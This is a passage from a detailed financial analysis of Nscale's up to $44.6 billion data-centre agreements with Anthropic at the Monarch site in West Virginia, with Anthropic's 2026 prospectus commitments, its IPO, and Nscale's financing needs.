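Nscale sent the regulator a confidential first draft of the prospectus on 17 February, according to Rijo. That was a month before it agreed to buy the Monarch site, so it was planning to go public well before Anthropic became a customer. The September version still left the number and price of the shares blank.

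### A series of agreements, with conditions

The $44.6 billion covers a series of agreements, although news reports in August described a single deal. The agreements can have different terms. EconoTimes, for instance, mentions a rule about starting dates that applies under one of them. If Anthropic could end one agreement and keep the rest, a failure in one part of the building might cost Nscale only part of the money. But if the companies tied the agreements together, the same failure could put all of it at risk.

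*AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, 李's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account of the conditions. Nscale has to reach certain milestones, which in a contract like this are usually deadlines for finishing specified parts of the work, and meet a strict standard for the continuing supply of computing. If it fails on either, it could lose the contract. Nscale also disclosed that nobody had yet made a binding commitment to finance the project.

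### What "up to" means

Anthropic would pay the full $44.6 billion only if Nscale delivered all the capacity and kept it running to the agreed standard for the whole term. Each megawatt Nscale failed to deliver would reduce the total by about $97 million. Outages could also reduce it, because Nscale's collections from Anthropic depend on whether the service is available, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic ended the agreements early because Nscale had broken a condition, it would not owe the remaining payments.

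Anthropic probably can't lower its bill by using less computing. Nscale's filing says its take-or-pay contracts give customers fixed prices and Nscale long-term cash flow. The filing is describing its contracts in general, but if Anthropic's agreements follow the same pattern, Anthropic must pay for all the capacity that Nscale delivers and Anthropic accepts, whether or not it uses it. The words "up to" would then mostly reflect uncertainty about how much Nscale will deliver, not about Anthropic's demand.

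### What happens if the building is late

If Nscale delivered the 460 megawatts in ten equal blocks, or tranches, each would be worth $4.46 billion over six years, or about $62 million a month.

If a tranche isn't ready on its due date, Anthropic doesn't have to pay for it yet, but Nscale still has to pay its lenders. If Nscale had borrowed $3 billion for the tranche at 10% interest, a six-month delay would cost it $150 million in interest. Nscale might also owe Anthropic a penalty. If Anthropic had paid for some of the computing in advance, the contract might require Nscale to return that money.

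Once the machines are ready, Anthropic decides whether to accept them. Under one of the agreements, the service term for each tranche begins only when Anthropic accepts it. This rule greatly affects how much a delay costs Nscale, as the example shows.

| What happens to the tranche | What Anthropic pays for it in total |
|---|---|
| Nscale delivers on time | $4.46 billion |
| Nscale is six months late, and the six years start on acceptance | $4.46 billion, but six months later |
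| Nscale is six months late, and the contract has a fixed end date | $4.09 billion |
| Anthropic ends the agreement before delivery | Nothing |

Starting the term on acceptance protects Nscale from permanently losing those six months of payments, and Anthropic from paying for computers it can't use. However, Anthropic would then pay a price agreed in 2026 for ageing chips until the middle of 2034, instead of the end of 2033.

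A longer delay could give Anthropic the right to leave. Contracts often give the supplier a cure period, which is time to fix a failure before the customer may end the agreement. With a 90-day cure period, a two-month delay would cost Nscale money, but Anthropic could leave only after a longer delay, such as six months. The prospectus doesn't give the length of any such period, though it would be one of the most important terms for a lender.

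Anthropic might not use its right to leave. If computing were still scarce in early 2028, it would probably prefer to wait a few more months, because it would struggle to find another 460 megawatts at short notice. If computing had become cheaper, it could leave or use the threat of leaving to get a lower price. Nscale is therefore most likely to lose Anthropic when it would have the most trouble finding another customer.

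Nscale's responsibility for a delay may also depend on the cause. The company acknowledges in the filing that the newest chips could arrive late despite its close relationship with Nvidia. Some contracts extend a supplier's deadlines for events it can't control. Without such a term, Nscale would be responsible to Anthropic for delays caused by Nvidia, Caterpillar or the state officials who decide on its air permit.

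After the building opens, the supply standard applies instead of the milestones. If the computers had to be available 99% of the time, Nscale would be allowed nearly 88 hours of downtime a year, and at 99.9% it would be allowed less than nine. Either standard could be hard to meet at Monarch, where Nscale couldn't draw power from the public grid if its own power plant failed.

### Two customers behind most of the contracts

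Nscale's signed and active contracts grew from $38 billion at the end of 2025 to about $51 billion in early August 2026. They then reached $103.4 billion by the end of the month, mainly because of Anthropic's agreements.

| Customer | Contracted value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | About $43.8 billion | 42% |
| All others | About $15 billion | 15% |

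Microsoft's part of the total is less exposed to a single failure because it comes from several agreements covering sites in more than one country. Those agreements, signed since late 2025, run until 2033. Anthropic's entire contract depends on one building, and without that contract Nscale's total would fall to about $59 billion.

Nscale will also have to divide its attention between the two customers. The Energy Mag reports that Nscale plans to start installing more than 66,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in Portugal in late 2027, when the first chips are also due at Monarch. Both installations would use the same new hardware, and each would be much larger than the 25,000 GPUs Nscale has put into service so far.

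Other neoclouds also rely heavily on a few customers. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Bloomberg estimated in March that Microsoft and Meta together made up about half of Nebius's, 李 reports. Those figures are shares of revenue, while Nscale's 85% is a share of contracts that are mostly for the future. Still, 85% is a high share for two customers, and Nscale acknowledges in the filing that a small number of customers provide most of its revenue.

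Some of the remaining $15 billion comes from companies with other ties to Nscale. Nvidia, its chip supplier and shareholder, has a $1.2 billion deal to rent capacity, according to ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. Nvidia has also guaranteed $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations in Texas. These arrangements help Nscale grow, but they are weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company with no stake in its success.

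Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, has committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs from Nscale, which is taking a stake in the startup as part of the deal, according to Deutscher. The total for the end of August probably includes only part of this order, if any, because Nscale's count of active and contracted GPUs, excluding Anthropic's building, had grown by only about 25,000 since early August.

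### The business as it stood

At the end of August, only $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion was active. Active capacity was 55 megawatts, 48 of them in leased data centres. Anthropic's building alone would have more than eight times that total capacity.

Nscale's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that the business is at an early stage. The revenue and costs below come from Rijo, and the 2025 loss comes from 金融界's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO* (2026).

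| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.4 million | $140.6 million |
| Direct cost of the service, before depreciation | $7.8 million | $189.6 million |
| Product and technology | $7.9 million | $51.3 million |
| Net loss | $368.9 million | $1,020.1 million |

Revenue grew more than thirteenfold, but the direct cost of providing the service grew faster and came to exceed revenue. One likely reason is that a neocloud has to pay for staff and leased space before customers start paying. Nscale expects its margins to rise once its systems are fully in service, partly because costs such as engineering should stay roughly level. That is plausible for a company whose sites are mostly unfinished, though the direct costs in the table exclude depreciation of the chips.

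The two cost lines exceed revenue by only about $100 million, so roughly $920 million of the loss comes from elsewhere in the accounts. Some of that may be non-cash accounting charges. In the first half of 2025, Nscale lost $369 million even though its revenue and its spending on services and technology were tiny. The loss is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the company is spending its cash.

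Nscale seems to be earning roughly the revenue one would expect from the contracts it calls active. Spread over 5.7 years, the average length of all its contracts, the $2.6 billion in active contracts would bring in about $456 million a year. Second-quarter revenue was a little over $100 million, or more than $400 million at an annual rate.

### The $18 billion shown to investors

Nscale also told potential investors that its contracts together could bring in about $18.1 billion a year in revenue and about $13.6 billion in adjusted profit, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. Nscale called these numbers illustrative and said they were not a formal forecast.

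The revenue figure depends on Nscale fulfilling every long-term contract it has signed and having all the main sites running at the same time. That can't happen before 2028, because Anthropic's first chips aren't due until late 2027. The figure is therefore for a good year near the end of the decade, and it is about 64 times Nscale's annualised revenue for the first half of 2026.

The adjusted profit of $13.6 billion must leave out most of the cost of Nscale's chips, because Nscale deducted only $4.5 billion of costs from its $18.1 billion in revenue. At the server prices Measured AI estimated, the chips for all of Nscale's contracts would cost about $68 billion, or $12 billion for each of the 5.7 years. After paying for them, Nscale might have less than $2 billion a year left for interest and shareholders. That estimate is probably too low, since some of the chips are older and cheaper.

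Nscale's spring forecasts also make the $18 billion harder to rely on. To reach the $1.5 billion of revenue it projected for 2026, Nscale would have to earn nearly ten times as much in the second half as in the first. The $30 billion it projected for 2027 is well above what its contracts would bring in if they were all running.

### OpenAI's departures and the tenants that followed

OpenAI had already pulled out of two Nscale projects in April 2026, before Microsoft left Monarch. The first was a data centre in Norway, which Nscale and Aker announced in July 2025. OpenAI was to be its anchor customer, the large first tenant that makes a project easier to finance. The second was a partnership with OpenAI and Nvidia in Britain, which Nscale announced two months later, as Bloomberg reported. Both projects were part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres.

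| Site | Tenant that left | Tenant that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | OpenAI | Microsoft, which enlarged an existing contract |
| Stargate project, Britain | OpenAI | Google, which planned to take OpenAI's place |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Microsoft | Anthropic, for one of three buildings |

Nscale can fairly say it found another large company each time, but the replacements were not equally good. Microsoft was already a customer at Narvik, so its bigger order there made Nscale more dependent on it. Google's involvement in Britain was only a plan when Nscale filed. At Monarch, Anthropic agreed to rent only about a third of the capacity that Microsoft had considered.

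All three replacements also came during a severe shortage of computing capacity. They are good evidence that Nscale could find tenants in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in late 2027 or 2028, when Anthropic might have a reason to leave and several other companies will be opening new data centres.

OpenAI left Narvik while still discussing how much capacity to rent, and Microsoft had signed only a letter of intent for Monarch, so their departures don't show that Nscale's customers break signed contracts. Anthropic is more firmly committed than either was. It can leave if Nscale fails to perform, but not just because its own plans change.

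### What the contracts are worth

The argument about Nscale's contracts extended to its valuation. The *Financial Times* reported that Nscale was aiming for a valuation of up to $35 billion, compared with $14.6 billion in March. FT Alphaville, the newspaper's financial commentary site, found that figure hard to justify for such a young company, according to The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026).

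A valuation of $35 billion would be about 125 times Nscale's annualized first-half revenue, so investors would be paying almost entirely for future business. It would also be about a third of the value of Nscale's contracts, whereas the March valuation was 38% of the contracts it had at the end of 2025. By that rough measure, investors would be paying slightly less per dollar of contracts than in March, but they would still lose heavily if a large part of the contracts produced no revenue.

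The Next Web had questioned the contract total before the Anthropic deal. In September, its article *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) pointed out that most of the latest increase came from capacity that Microsoft and Google had turned down. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called Nscale a "puny, relatively new entrant" but acknowledged its rapid growth.

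The filing supports what critics said about the unbuilt sites. Contracts worth about $101 billion were not yet active, and Nscale was relying on 11 unfinished projects to fulfil them. The Energy Mag had noted before the filing that Nscale hadn't disclosed how much of its contracted value depended on construction milestones or other conditions. The S-1 partly fills that gap by disclosing that Anthropic's 43% share is subject to such conditions.

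Microsoft's and Google's decisions to pass on Monarch are a weaker argument. Both companies had their own reasons, and Anthropic needed computers more urgently. Their decisions do suggest that Nscale had few comparable buyers to choose from, but they don't make Anthropic's contract less binding.

Nscale's best argument is that it has signed contracts and already borrowed against some of them. Nscale (2026) said both parts of its $3 billion loan package for Texas and North Carolina had received investment-grade ratings. Lenders were evidently willing to finance some of Nscale's unfinished projects on good terms.

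The Anthropic agreements had no such backing. 李 reports that Redburn, a research firm owned by Rothschild & Co, argues that revenue growth at companies like Nscale depends closely on whether they can get finance. Monarch is an extreme case, because Nscale can't reach Anthropic's milestones without raising far more than it borrowed in August. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale put the amount at $30 billion or more in a November amendment to the filing.

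## October and November 2026: the deal in Anthropic's own prospectus

Anthropic disclosed the Nscale agreement in its S-1, two months after the first news reports. It published the S-1 on 26 October 2026, ahead of a Nasdaq listing, and announced the filing the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Resvoll (2026), in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*, reported from Norway that the S-1 described extensive commitments to Nscale. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and 10 November.

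*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the 10 November version with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and landlords. Of 18 relationships, only those with Nscale, Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX are named in both sides' filings. Nscale, which also disclosed the agreement in a prospectus, could hardly have left Anthropic out, because the contract's yearly value is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Anthropic's minimum is worth about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which mentions only "a private company".

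### A maximum for Nscale, minimums for the hyperscalers

Anthropic's commitment to Nscale is for up to $44.6 billion, the same sum as in Nscale's prospectus. It depends on financing that Nscale had yet to find when Anthropic listed, according to a note by the analyst Nick Patience. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found in the November text that the agreement also carries a "best efforts" obligation to obtain that financing. Such a clause usually means a company must try hard to raise the money but hasn't necessarily broken the contract if lenders refuse. If lenders refused, Anthropic would owe nothing for computers it never received, but it might have no claim for damages either.

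By contrast, Anthropic describes its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft as minimums. The table's terms for these three companies come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Sum | Period | Average per year | What could release Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Not given |
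| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | A serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | A serious breach, or late capacity, tranche by tranche |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years from late 2027 | $7.4 billion | No financing, missed milestones or poor service |

The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", a final payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic has bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it will still owe the other $21.3 billion. Anthropic must therefore pay the three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, provided the suppliers deliver it.

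Nscale's prospectus suggests that Anthropic likewise has to pay for everything Nscale delivers, used or not. The Microsoft contract is almost the same size and also excuses Anthropic from paying for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Unlike Microsoft, which can pay for its own data centres, Nscale has to borrow for Monarch before it can earn anything there.

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic classed about $213.8 billion of its commitments as open to termination or subject to conditions before they start, such as a supplier's ability to secure financing, buildings or permits. The Nscale deal fits that description, and its $44.6 billion would be about a fifth of that total. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the total by the end of September 2027, which is also consistent with Nscale's building, where the first chips are due late that year.

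Anthropic added a warning that suppliers who can't get affordable financing may deliver contracted capacity late, in smaller amounts, at a different price or not at all. One of Anthropic's August deals was already in trouble by the time the company listed. Patience says Anthropic may terminate its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline for securing a lease on the data centre. Conditions like Nscale's can evidently put a deal at risk within three months of signing.

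Some of Anthropic's other contracts are much more open-ended. According to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, it has agreed to dedicated power and data centre arrangements that start at 20 years and pass on fuel costs without a cap, and some of the planned sites will burn gas to generate their own electricity. Monarch will burn gas too, but Nscale's contract is for six years, so these terms probably belong to other sites. If Anthropic had to pay for Monarch's fuel separately, the extra cost would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

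### Why the totals run from $475 billion to $895 billion

News reports have given several totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. Most of these totals come from the same prospectus but count different things, and some predate the November amendments.

| Total | What it counts | Nscale's $44.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases at 30 June | Not included |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not begun at 30 June | Not included |
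| About $245 billion | Minimums added or amended after 30 June | Probably included |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from the main suppliers | Included |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals plus an estimate for future Google chips | Unclear |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Included |
| About $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Included |

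The $475 billion figure comes from Kahn, who counts at least $389.9 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, plus the deals with Nscale and Lambda. The $389.9 billion is the sum of these amounts in the October filing: $110.0 billion for Amazon, $114.5 billion for Google (before the November increase), $44.9 billion for Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Nscale and Lambda add $79.5 billion, which leaves less than $6 billion for smaller suppliers.

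SpaceX's share is much less firm than the rest. Anthropic signed more agreements with SpaceX after the one in May, and at full delivery the payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month. Either company can give 90 days' notice of termination once initial periods end in January and March 2027. A total that includes all $120.5 billion assumes neither company gives notice before 2029.

Kahn's figure of up to $750 billion also includes deals to lease chips. One way to reach it is to add the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of rent on five-year chip leases, and $150 billion for Google chips in 2028 to 2031. The $150 billion is the top of an estimated range, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of commitments.

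Forlini adds the same estimate, $125 billion to $150 billion, to $417 billion of signed deals, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. The article dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right. On that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't begun, or about $105 billion even if none of it overlapped. The $417 billion must be from a later date, and whether it includes Nscale depends on that date.

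The $321.4 billion in leases is a separate category, covering chips and buildings that Anthropic will start to use between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic had signed these leases by 30 June, before it reached any agreement with Nscale. By date, the Nscale agreement belongs with the roughly $245 billion added afterwards, although Anthropic calls those additions minimums and the Nscale figure is a maximum. Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so adding them together doesn't give a reliable total.

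Anthropic left its own total blank in October. On 2 November it gave a figure of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This is the best figure for most purposes because it covers both purchases and leases and includes agreements from the autumn. Anthropic may not have to pay all of it, since nearly a quarter is conditional or open to termination.

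Even counted in full, Nscale's $44.6 billion is 5.0% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments. EconoTimes' slightly higher total of $900.9 billion gives the same percentage. The three hyperscalers' minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31%. Losing Nscale would delay some of Anthropic's growth but leave about 95% of the commitments in place.

### Long commitments and customers who can leave

The main criticism of these commitments is that Anthropic must pay its suppliers for years, even if its customers buy less. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Many can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. If they did, revenue would fall within weeks, but Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon would continue into the 2030s.

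Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy. Stricter enforcement could remove that revenue, which is roughly $2 billion.

The gap between Anthropic's commitments and its revenue depends on the period. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the 12 months after 30 September. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion. If sales stayed at that level, revenue would fall about $2 billion short of those payments, even before staff costs.

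Sales are unlikely to stop growing so suddenly. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue for the same 12 months under two assumptions. If growth fades quickly, Anthropic would take in $81.7 billion, which would cover the commitments but leave only $12 billion for everything else. If growth continues at the third quarter's pace, it would take in $193.6 billion. The range is wide because, at Anthropic's present size, a few months of faster or slower growth greatly change its revenue.

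So far, customers have used their freedom to buy more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. They could cut their spending just as freely, though, and a year of exceptional growth is weak evidence of how they would behave in a recession or after a competitor released a better model.

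Anthropic owns very little equipment, which limits its options in a downturn. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of what it spent on computing. It couldn't raise much money by selling equipment, and would have to negotiate with its suppliers or find other companies to take over the capacity.

In a part of the business it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases a building early and waits to commit to most of the chips until it knows more about what it needs. It can't wait under the Nscale agreement, because Nscale supplies the building and a specific generation of chips together.

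### Two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing

Anthropic first responds to the criticism by saying that it earns more than two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. This was true in the second quarter of 2026, but not for the first half of the year as a whole.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
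|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| First half | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.80 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 |

The first-quarter row is the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures. The longer trend favours Anthropic, because in 2025 its computing cost 60% more than its revenue. But the second quarter was the best of the three, and the figure had dropped below two dollars again before the company went public.

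Kahn gives a higher computing cost for the first half, $9.7 billion for research and development plus $2.4 billion to serve customers, which would lower the result to about $1.35. The $9.7 billion alone is more than Anthropic's total computing expense of $8.9 billion, so it probably includes other research costs, such as pay. The $8.9 billion total is better to use here, and it agrees with the $5.6 billion Forlini gives for the second quarter.

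Anthropic blames the weaker third quarter mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. The explanation is plausible. To get back to two dollars on the same revenue, Anthropic would have needed to spend about $1.4 billion less, which is 28% of what it spent on the short-term computing. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX earned $5.03 billion from one unnamed customer in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

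Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, which gives it a good reason to sign long contracts such as Nscale's. But if SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic would lose some of its SpaceX computers by early April, months before Nscale's first chips are due.

The ratio also leaves out staff, marketing and every other cost. After those, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter. Without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half is a poor measure of the business, because Anthropic records a charge whenever the convertible notes it issued to Amazon rise in value.

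### How much the customers have promised

As a second answer, Anthropic is moving business customers onto non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in return for a discount on tokens. These contracts would make Anthropic's income more like its obligations and give lenders more confidence in data centres built for the company.

At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, meaning revenue under signed contracts for services it hadn't yet provided. That was two thirds of its first-half revenue and less than its second-quarter revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments to suppliers on the same date were almost 25 times as large. The first-half computing bill of $8.9 billion would have used up most of the $10.8 billion, some of which customers won't pay for years.

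The multi-year contracts are therefore a real but still small change. Their discount also reduces what Anthropic earns from each token, including from customers who would have stayed anyway.

Anthropic's cash is a stronger reason to think it can pay over the next few years. According to Sean, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit, together about twice what it expected to pay on its commitments in the coming year. Payments to Nscale start only once the machines work. The danger comes later in the decade, when more of the contracts will be running at once.

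### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Krudy (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company also increased the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026), an Associated Press report. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

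Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. American share indexes were at seven-month lows, so a rising market doesn't explain the gain.

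The offering totaled $93.5 billion, more than first reported, because the banks used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. Anthropic (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Several of them sell chips or computing to Anthropic, so part of their investment may return to them as revenue.

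Anthropic therefore gained about $117.6 billion before fees. Adding the cash, investments and credit it already had brings the total to roughly $264 billion. That is nearly four times the commitments due in the year to September 2027, but only 30% of the $895.4 billion.

Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". The investor Ken Fisher advised people to think carefully before buying at or just after the listing, because better chances often come later.

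### Was the August deal made for the share sale?

Some reports linked the Nscale agreement to Anthropic's listing from the start. 杨 argued in *Anthropic再砸450亿美元，上市前加速“囤算力* that the summer deals were part of a strategy to lock in computing capacity before the share sale. In this view, long contracts secured the capacity Anthropic needed and signalled strong demand to potential investors.

The timing is consistent with Anthropic signing the Nscale deal because of its planned listing, but doesn't show that it did. Anthropic sent the regulator a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, nearly three months before news of the deal, and its managers knew that investors would soon examine any contract they signed. A shortage of computing was also an obvious worry for anyone buying the shares, and a new supplier helped to address it.

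Anthropic's need for computers explains the deal at least as well. The company rationed Claude in the spring, and it says in the prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its supply. The shortage hadn't ended by November. Patience cites a Futurum survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Parekh quotes The Information's argument that each server Anthropic switches on sooner could be extremely profitable.

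The data centre's schedule would also have given Anthropic a reason to sign in August even if it had planned to remain private. Anthropic buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, and there were about 15 months between the Nscale agreement and the first chips. The building had also become available only that summer, when Microsoft withdrew.

Anthropic's behaviour doesn't look much like a publicity campaign either. It publicly supported AMD's announcement in July, after submitting the draft prospectus, but said nothing about Nscale in August. Confidentiality or legal caution could explain the silence, so this is weak evidence. The deal was also awkward to show investors, who learned from the prospectus that it depended on financing Nscale didn't have. At 5% of the total, it could have added little to the impression the Google and Amazon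 contracts had already made.

The deal may still have helped the sale, and Anthropic's managers may have welcomed that, but the available evidence supports only a connection in time.

The case is much stronger for Nscale. TNW reported that the agreement came just weeks before Nscale's planned New York listing, and 杨 called a tenant of Anthropic's standing crucial to the listing. Without the agreement, Nscale would have had to show investors a campus that Microsoft had just abandoned, with no customer to replace Microsoft.

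## October to December 2026: a second building, missing finance and a postponed listing

Nscale was seeking a second large contract at Monarch before it had the money to fulfil the first. On 19 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was in talks to rent another building on the campus. It would have about the same capacity as the first (460 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips) and cost about the same ($45 billion).

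### The talks about more of Monarch

Reuters couldn't verify Bloomberg's report at first, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to KSL's *Anthropic, Nscale in talks for new $45 billion AI cloud computing deal*. Later that day, Reuters's own source confirmed the site, price and capacity, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). The report of talks is therefore fairly well supported, although Bloomberg warned that the details could change.

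Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic has a right of first refusal on the third building, so Nscale must offer it to Anthropic before renting it to anyone else. This lets Anthropic wait to see how much computing it needs. It could also make the building harder for Nscale to rent, because another company might negotiate for months and then lose the capacity to Anthropic.

Anthropic and Nscale don't appear to have signed a second deal by early December. Dina reports that Nscale had $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts on 12 November. That was only $2.4 billion more than at the end of August, so the total can't include a second $45 billion deal. News reports in December still put Anthropic's business with Nscale at $44.6 billion, the value of the four contracts that EconoTimes counts in the September prospectus.

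A second building would raise Anthropic's share of Nscale's contracts from 42% to about 59%, making Nscale much more dependent on Anthropic. Nscale would also have to finance two buildings at once. Both sides may therefore have a reason to wait, since a second contract is worth little to Anthropic if Nscale can't pay for the first building.

The talks also became public at a bad time for companies that borrow to build data centres. KSL reports that CoreWeave's shares had slumped the week before over its $50 billion of debt, which set off a wider fall in AI stocks. Microsoft's withdrawal from the Loughton site became public at about the same time. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, saw the withdrawal as a threat to Nscale's stock market listing.

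### Nscale's accounts at the end of September

Nscale published preliminary results for the first nine months of 2026 in the amended prospectus it filed on 12 November. The third-quarter figures below are the nine-month figures minus those for the first half.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $140.6 million | About $167 million | $307.5 million |
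| Net loss | $1.02 billion | About $0.67 billion | $1.69 billion |

Nscale had more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half. In the first nine months of 2025, it had only $21.3 million in revenue and lost $433.3 million. Active contracts rose from $2.6 billion at the end of August to about $6.4 billion in mid-November, so some of the unfinished sites were evidently starting to operate. But to meet its spring forecast for 2026, Nscale would need about seven times as much revenue in the fourth quarter as in the third.

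Nscale's debt grew much faster than its revenue. It owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025, $137.4 million at the end of June and $5.5 billion at the end of September. Most of the increase probably came from about $3 billion in loans for Texas and North Carolina, which closed on 31 August, and more than $3 billion of convertible financing, which Nscale agreed in September. Together these exceed $5.5 billion, but Nscale draws the August loans in stages and may have drawn only part of them by the end of September.

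Convertible financing is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The lender takes the shares if the company does well, but can still ask for its money back if the company does badly. This kind of loan suits a company about to list because investors don't have to agree on an exact share price first, but Nscale has to repay whatever the lenders don't convert.

### How a company raises $30 billion

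The amended prospectus puts the further cost of the Anthropic project at $30 billion or more. That is over five times everything Nscale owed at the end of September, and about twice what investors valued the company at in March.

Shareholders' money usually pays for the land, design and equipment deposits first, when a lender would have little to sell if the project failed. Nscale was already at this stage in the spring, when it agreed to buy the site and took over the engine order. Lenders also want shareholders to have a good deal of their own money at risk, because shareholders bear the first losses.

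Loans for the building and power plant come next. Both should last for decades, so the owner can repay these loans slowly. Before lending, a bank would normally want to see the permits, a construction contract with a fixed or capped price, and a signed tenant. Monarch has a tenant but was still waiting for its air permit at the start of December.

The chips are the largest expense but are paid for last. With a delayed draw loan, the borrower doesn't owe interest on the full sum from the start. Because chips lose value quickly, the lender usually wants a claim on the customer's payments as well as on the chips. Global Data Center Hub writes that Anthropic's suppliers can finance their data centres because Anthropic has promised to pay them.

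The borrower on Nscale's Texas loan, for example, is a separate company called Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, does little besides own one project. If the project fails, lenders can normally take the SPV's chips and contracts but have little or no claim on the rest of Nscale. The separation also protects the lenders, because trouble at another Nscale site is less likely to affect the Texas project.

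The August loans also suggest roughly how much Nscale could borrow against Anthropic's chips. Nscale says the North Carolina loan provides up to $1.2 billion for a site of up to 40 megawatts, or about $30 million per megawatt. At that rate, 460 megawatts would support a loan of $13.8 billion. The Texas loan provides up to $1.85 billion for about 275 megawatts, or $6.7 million per megawatt, which can cover only a small part of the chips. Even on the North Carolina terms, Nscale would have to find about $16 billion more from other lenders and shareholders.

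Anthropic's contract is also harder to borrow against than an unconditional promise, because Anthropic can leave if Nscale fails to obtain finance or misses its milestones. A lender can remove the first risk by providing the money, but it would then have billions of dollars in a project that could still lose its tenant by running late. The lender could ask Nscale's shareholders to put in more money or a stronger company to guarantee that the building will be finished.

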